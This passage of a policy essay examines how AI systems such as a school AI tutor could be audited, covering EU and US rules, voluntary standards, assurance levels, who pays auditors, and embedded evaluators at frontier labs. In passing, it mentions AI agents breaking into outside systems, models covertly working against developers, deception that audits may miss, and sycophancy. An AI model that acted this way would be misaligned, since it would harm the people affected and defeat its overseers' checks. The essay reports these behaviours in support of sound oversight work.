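A state school in the EU might have to write a fundamental rights impact assessment for an AI tutor, since the AI Act treats systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk, even when a teacher uses the results only to steer a pupil's learning. The school would have to consider who might be harmed, which the company's return rate doesn't show. But it would be predicting those harms before it had any results. Article 27 requires no control group, no test of unaided work and no independent auditor. The school would send the assessment's results to a national supervisory authority and update the assessment when circumstances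 changed.

Ragnedda and Ruiu note that the Act encourages organisations to involve affected groups only "where appropriate", and they suggest making this mandatory for important public uses. They also worry that audits that begin after an institution has chosen the system's objective may give an unfair policy a good technical report. An Article 27 assessment comes before use, so it could in principle lead a school to reject the tutor, but the article does not require the school to do so, however serious the risks listed in the assessment.

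No organisation has to comply yet. The duty was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed it in the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July. The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* that the high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as education, employment and credit, which are the uses Article 27 covers. There is therefore no evidence yet of how well the assessments work.

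### The 2026 laws on auditors and frontier developers

Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* describes two laws that California Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026 to regulate AI auditors. SB 813 sets standards for "independent verification organizations", which would employ people to evaluate AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a registry of evaluators. Newsom also appointed a group of experts to advise by November on whether the most powerful AI developers should have evaluators embedded in their companies, and whether the state should define an adequate audit.

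The state regulated the profession before deciding what an adequate audit should contain. This order makes some sense, because a list of values is of little use without people competent to audit against it. But a registered auditor could still examine only security, or only bias, and call the result an AI audit.

Illinois's SB 315, a 2026 measure separate from the state's employment law, covers frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models. In Congress, the Frontier Act would put testing requirements into federal law.

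Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they assess a system only because the law requires it. Evidence from New York supports him, as Gerchick and colleagues found that nearly every audit reported results only for the groups that Local Law 144 names, leaving out age and disability. California should expect similarly limited audits if it defines an adequate audit narrowly. Guidelines O'Shaughnessy co-wrote recommend a wide range of expertise, from privacy and cybersecurity to mental health, and an examination of the incentives inside AI companies.

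### Voluntary standards

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework organises a company's work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It describes trustworthy AI as valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, privacy-enhanced, and fair, with harmful bias managed. These are mostly properties of a system. The framework sets no minimum scores, and NIST does not certify companies against it. Ragnedda and Ruiu note that an organisation following the framework also decides whether an AI system is appropriate at all.

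ISO/IEC 42001 is a 2023 standard for managing AI within an organisation. It requires the organisation to assess how its systems could affect individuals, groups and society, but lets it choose the measures. An outside body can certify that the management system meets the standard. A certificate would show that the tutoring company had a process for considering pupils' wellbeing, but would not be evidence that they were well.

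IEEE 7010 comes closest to an outcome audit against many values. This 2020 recommended practice for assessing how AI affects human wellbeing covers twelve domains: life satisfaction, emotions, psychological wellbeing, health, education, work, community, culture, economy, environment, government and human settlements. The developer identifies the people a system could affect, chooses indicators for the relevant domains, collects data and uses the results to improve the system, then repeats the process. An AI tutor's developer could track pupils' sense of community as well as their marks. But the practice is voluntary, the developer does the assessment itself, and a bad result has no consequence unless the developer chooses to act on it.

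### Which values each regime covers

| Regime | Values it covers | Measure it prescribes | What follows from a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Equal treatment by sex, race and ethnicity | Impact ratio | Nothing under this law |
| Digital Services Act | Fundamental rights, civic discourse, public security, health, protection of minors, wellbeing | None | A plan to comply, and possibly a fine |
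| AI Act, Article 27 | Fundamental rights | None | The organisation's own planned response |
| NIST framework | Safety, reliability, security, transparency, explainability, privacy, fairness | None | The organisation decides |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Effects on individuals, groups and society | None | The certifier can withhold a certificate if the process is deficient |
| IEEE 7010 | Twelve domains of wellbeing | Indicators that the developer chooses | The developer decides |

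The table omits the California laws because they concern auditors rather than effects on people. Local Law 144 is the only regime in the table that prescribes a formula, and it covers the fewest values.

None of these laws and standards requires anyone to measure whether people learn more, keep their friends or remain able to manage without the system. The Charter's right to education mainly protects access to schooling, which doesn't guarantee that a pupil learns anything. IEEE 7010 has domains for education and community but not for independence. The tutoring company could meet every requirement in the table while its pupils became unable to write an essay alone. For now, a school that wants to test for this has to include the test in its own contract.

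## Who carries out the audit and what they may see and publish

A school that puts an audit into its contract has to decide who will carry it out. The tutoring company's own staff know the product best, and Raji and colleagues (2020) published an audit process for use inside the company that builds a system. But parents have little reason to trust a good report that a company has written about itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside audits of the companies that build the most capable models, and describes the procedures in enough detail for a school to borrow them.

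### Dividing the work

The people who choose the values should not be the people who measure them, and neither group should depend on the company.

| Job | Who could do it for the tutor | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the list of values and a minimum for each | The school's governors, after hearing pupils, parents and teachers | They publish their reasons and any objections |
| Choose the measures | The auditor | She records them before she has results |
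| Keep some requirements hidden | The auditor | The company agrees not to view, keep or train on her tests |
| Test | The auditor, with specialists in teaching and mental health | A lead auditor answers for the whole audit |
| Publish | The auditor | The company may correct facts but not conclusions |
| Order a change | The governors, or a regulator with the power to do so | The contract names the findings that require a change |

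The middle four rows closely follow Brundage and colleagues, who want the auditor to define her own metrics and standards of success because a company could pick ones it will pass. She records them in advance so that she can't later choose whichever measure gives the most striking result, but she may still widen her inquiry if she finds something unexpected. To check that the company kept its promise about hidden tests, she can plant distinctive text in them and later look for signs that a model was trained on it.

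The first and last rows are harder to base on the paper. Its criteria come from laws, industry standards, experts and the company's own commitments, all of which may omit what a particular school cares about. Its auditors can recommend fixes but not impose them. Facebook's researchers were similarly limited when they reported that the ranking rewarded divisive posts. The school therefore needs a contract that states what happens after a bad finding.

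### What each kind of access reveals

If the auditor can only use the tutor as a pupil would, she can see how the current version answers her questions. Internal access lets her compare versions, switch off safety filters and read the tutor's standing instructions, which might include an order to end every answer with an invitation to continue. Documents can show what the company knew and when. Staff can tell her things nobody wrote down, such as the unease of testers who thought OpenAI's sycophantic model "felt" slightly off.

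She needs usage data to see what pupils do with the tutor, including how often they ask for an answer before trying the problem, how many talk to it after midnight, and whether weaker pupils get finished essays while stronger ones get hints. The values at stake are independence, rest, relationships and fair treatment. A benchmark can show that the tutor will write an essay, but not how many essays it writes. She can't measure learning or loneliness even from complete logs, so she has to test the pupils or ask them.

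Pupils' conversations are private, so the auditor may have to analyse them on the company's premises or in a system that releases only summary results. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that protects both sides' data, though only on small systems not in public use.

The paper sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), according to how much confidence they justify.

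| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, and limited internal information | Gaps between the company's documents and its practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Some of the system's internals, decision records, staff interviews | Problems outside her samples, and sustained concealment | $1 million or more |
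| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, and authority to examine any part of the company | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Also tamper-evident records and inspections at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1 the auditor mostly takes the company's word for what she cannot test. At AAL-2 she repeats some of the company's own evaluations and checks that the model she tested is the one customers use. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was already achievable, AAL-2 would be achievable by mid-year, and the two higher levels might follow in 2027 if investment began soon.

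Audits at higher levels also cover more. An AAL-1 audit covers one system, while an AAL-3 audit covers a wider range of risks and can examine anything the company does. But the paper's list of risks leaves out some things a school cares about, so even an AAL-3 audit might not show whether pupils can still work alone.

No single school could afford even the lowest level, but 1,000 schools could share a $300,000 audit for $300 each. They would probably need two audits, one of the tutor and one of the model it runs on. If the tutoring company builds its product on another developer's model, the company falls outside the paper's proposal, which covers only developers. Brundage and colleagues think an audit of such a product is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model. An audit of the developer alone would not show how the tutor affects pupils.

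Findings also go out of date. The paper recommends checking things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, once or twice a year, and reviewing major changes as they happen. Software would continuously monitor what changes fastest, including how people use the system. An auditor would withdraw or downgrade her approval once the conditions behind it no longer held.

### Who pays the auditor

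Most proposals leave the developer paying for its own audit. One influential version would create licensed independent verification organisations, the kind of body that California's new law sets standards for. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic described a similar scheme in 2023, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, promotes the current one. Under Fathom's proposal:

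1. The government sets standards for outcomes and licenses organisations to check them.
2. A developer can choose to join, in return for partial protection from some kinds of legal liability.
3. If it joins, one of the licensed organisations must certify it.
4. An organisation that fails to ensure the standards can lose its licence.

Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, compares this with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans together and paid an agency to rate the bundle. If an analyst thought a bundle didn't deserve the top rating, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. The agencies had government approval too, but they lost customers at once if they were strict, while any penalty for being lax would come years later and be too small to threaten them. For the same reason, Scholl expects verification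 organisations to check the legal minimum as quickly and cheaply as possible.

The advocates' main answer is that an organisation that approves bad systems risks losing its licence and therefore its business. They also hope that competition will produce better tests. The threat of losing the licence is credible only if the government can recognise a bad audit, which is especially hard for a long list of values. A bond defaults on a particular date, but if pupils gradually become less able to work alone, nobody may notice for years, and by then there will be several other possible explanations. Scholl also points out that Fathom's organisations could punish a client only by refusing to certify it, which would cut off their own income, while Hadfield and Clark's could impose lesser penalties.

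Regulators could assign auditors at random, which would stop developers from choosing a lenient one. Scholl objects that this would also remove the competition that is supposed to improve the tests. A public body could preserve some of this competition by having a second auditor repeat a sample of audits and assigning more work to the organisations whose results are confirmed. Brundage and colleagues suggest making repeat audits one task of an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies.

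It is difficult to limit how much an auditor relies on each client's fees when there are so few large developers. Other fields commonly limit each client to 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees, but an auditor with five equal clients gets 20% from each. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants companies and governments to pool the money for audits instead. Pooled funding seems the better remedy, because no developer could then reward a favourable report with another contract.

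It would not make the auditor fully independent, because she also depends on the developer for access. Evaluators have told Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind both of the state's auditor laws, that they are careful because they want companies to let them back in. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, takes no payment from AI companies. But NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that METR acknowledges it has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, because they give it access to unreleased models and free computing. Some of its staff also have close personal relationships with people who work at those companies.

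The same article shows how little time evaluators can demand. SecureBio, which tests models' biological capabilities, agreed to spend five business days on OpenAI's Astra model before its release and got four. Under AEF-1, the voluntary standard that SecureBio follows, 20 are often necessary. Four days might be enough to benchmark an AI tutor's behaviour, but not to find out whether pupils learn.

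### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

In September 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside his company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said he would do the same. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They agreed to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions and values, and to have an independent auditor or evaluator assess their safety practices.

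Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who may carry out the audits, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with very different audits. This gap is real, though Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules.

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) promises evaluators access comparable to an employee's, so they can watch models during training, follow decisions and talk to staff. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for now, though it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

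Accenture also has a business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of its AI tools. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that, on the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 researchers published a letter calling for embedded evaluators that have no other significant commercial business with frontier AI companies. Accenture does not appear to meet this condition. But the arrangement is not exclusive, and Anthropic was also negotiating with METR, which would use its own funds.

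OpenAI followed on 16 November with the four organisations named in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

- Apollo Research will study whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and will assess its monitoring.
- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests.
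- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

This is less than Altman seemed to promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's team may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved, and must involve the company before having a substantive conversation with anyone else. According to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, none of the four can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

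Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve the members of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the objection does not depend on the magazine's motives. If a tutoring company could choose which teachers an auditor interviewed, a school would be right to discount what those teachers said.

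### Who controls publication

The most detailed public terms are Apollo's with OpenAI, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Apollo will publish two reports, including a list of the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. If information is removed, Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions.

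Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. This restriction protects OpenAI from rumour, and it may do little harm where training records can confirm what an employee says. It would do much more harm to an audit of wellbeing or honesty, where an experienced tester's unease may be the only early evidence.

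The September letter calls for evaluators to have full editorial control. Brundage and colleagues accept more secrecy, proposing that the company's board and sometimes a regulator receive the complete report, while the public gets a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. An arbitrator would settle disputes over what to remove. For a school this may be a reasonable compromise if the summary gives a result for every value. Otherwise the company could withhold its worst result by calling it confidential.

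The timing of publication is also in dispute. According to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), OpenAI wants time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. A delay makes sense for security flaws, which attackers could exploit, but less sense for flattery, because users who know about it can protect themselves at once. A contract could allow a fixed delay for security findings and almost none for the rest. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, recommends detailed public reports at least every three months and clear ways for assessors to escalate a concern.

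### Auditing wellbeing, autonomy and fairness

So far these institutions have focused on catastrophic risks. GovAI's three priorities are how AI agents inside a company are monitored, what permissions those agents have, and whether models are aligned. OpenAI's four assessors have similar tasks.

Brundage and colleagues propose broader audits that would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and "emergent social phenomena", such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or its encouragement of self-harm. They found that the main state laws on frontier AI in California and New York omit this last category, and that company policies and the EU's code of practice include it only in part. Brundage and colleagues deliberately exclude the gradual loss of skills as people rely on AI, though they say they don't oppose auditing it. Their audits would therefore cover a pupil's emotional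 dependence on the tutor, but not the loss of her ability to write an essay. Their examples for the four categories also don't include unequal treatment of different groups.

Much of the existing audit process could be used to check a longer list of values. An evaluator with an employee's access could read the experiments a company has already run on its users, which may show how its product affects those values. Facebook's data scientists, for example, knew about the effects of its ranking long before the public did. The evaluator could also ask the company to run a new trial with a comparison group, which outsiders can rarely arrange.

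The staff and the schedule would have to change. Someone who is good at detecting deception in a model may know little about adolescent loneliness, and a six-week pilot is too short to measure it. Expanding the existing teams' work without adding people or time would weaken their work on catastrophic risks. This is a good reason to have a separate team audit wellbeing and fairness, with the same rights of access.

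Companies would also need a reason to agree to audits. Brundage expects insurers and large customers to demand them even without a law, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Insurers will care about self-harm if it leads to lawsuits, but they have little reason to care whether pupils can still write essays on their own. The pressure to check users' independence would therefore have to come from customers such as schools.

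### Asking who set the objective

Even a wide and independent audit can take a system's purpose for granted. Ragnedda and Ruiu call this "bias laundering" because a political choice about what to predict gains the authority of an audit, even if the auditor doesn't intend to hide anything. They propose a four-question "power test" to prevent it.

1. Who defined the problem? The audit would record who chose the objective, what alternatives they considered and why they thought the proxy represented the real goal. The tutoring company would have to defend its return rate.
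2. Who controls the system? A public body's contract should guarantee access to documents, records of changes and independent testing, and should let it switch supplier without losing essential data.
3. Who benefits, and who bears the errors? If the tutor saves the school money but teachers spend their evenings checking whether pupils wrote their own essays, the audit should count those hours as a cost.
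4. Who can contest a decision? Affected people need a responsible person to appeal to and a timely remedy. They should also be able to influence the objective before anyone uses the system.

Ragnedda and Ruiu would add these questions to existing impact assessments and procurement reviews instead of creating a new agency. This keeps the cost low, but it lets institutions that may not want to change their plans decide what to do with the answers. Amsterdam, for example, went ahead with its Smart Check pilot after a council of welfare recipients told it to stop.

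### Community auditors

Ordinary people could help answer such questions. In *Beyond Bias Detection*, Jackson, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) asked 110 people without specialist training to assess descriptions of 13 government systems that use algorithms. Participants first worked through an example with a fictional social worker who showed them how to consider a system's effects.

The participants applied fairly consistent ideas of fairness while adjusting to each case, and their risk ratings agreed with the severity that experts had assigned. But participants who recognised a bias often did not make it a priority for the system's design. Jackson and colleagues conclude that a good auditor both finds errors and exposes hidden conflicts between values.

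The study supports giving the public a role in choosing the values and discussing trade-offs. It offers less evidence about testing, since participants read descriptions rather than examining working systems or their effects. Eric's compassion and his work with disadvantaged people may also have influenced them. The gap between noticing a bias and acting on it suggests that an auditor should help participants turn each concern into a checkable requirement.

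### Whether auditors would make political choices

An audit that covers more values involves more questions on which citizens disagree. An unelected auditor who decides how much independence a pupil should give up for better marks is making education policy. Freedman proposes that governments make the political choices and verification organisations establish the facts. Scholl doubts that the facts would stay out of politics, citing vaccines, which are safe but still politically contested.

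One could draw a different reply from Ragnedda and Ruiu's argument, that a narrow audit also involves political choices. Auditors who checked only how well the health-care algorithm predicted cost would have accepted the decision to treat cost as need. Leaving independence off the tutor's list also favours whoever benefits when pupils depend on the tutor.

Dividing the work between the governors and the auditor answers part of the objection. If the governors set the list and the minimums, parents can challenge them or vote them out, and the auditor only reports whether the tutor has met the standard. But some choices about measurement are still political. With Amsterdam's welfare model, the definition of fairness largely determined which group the model appeared to treat worse. For disputed values like fairness, the auditor should have less freedom to choose her own measures than Brundage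 and colleagues propose. She could report the result under each serious definition and let the governors decide in public which one to use.
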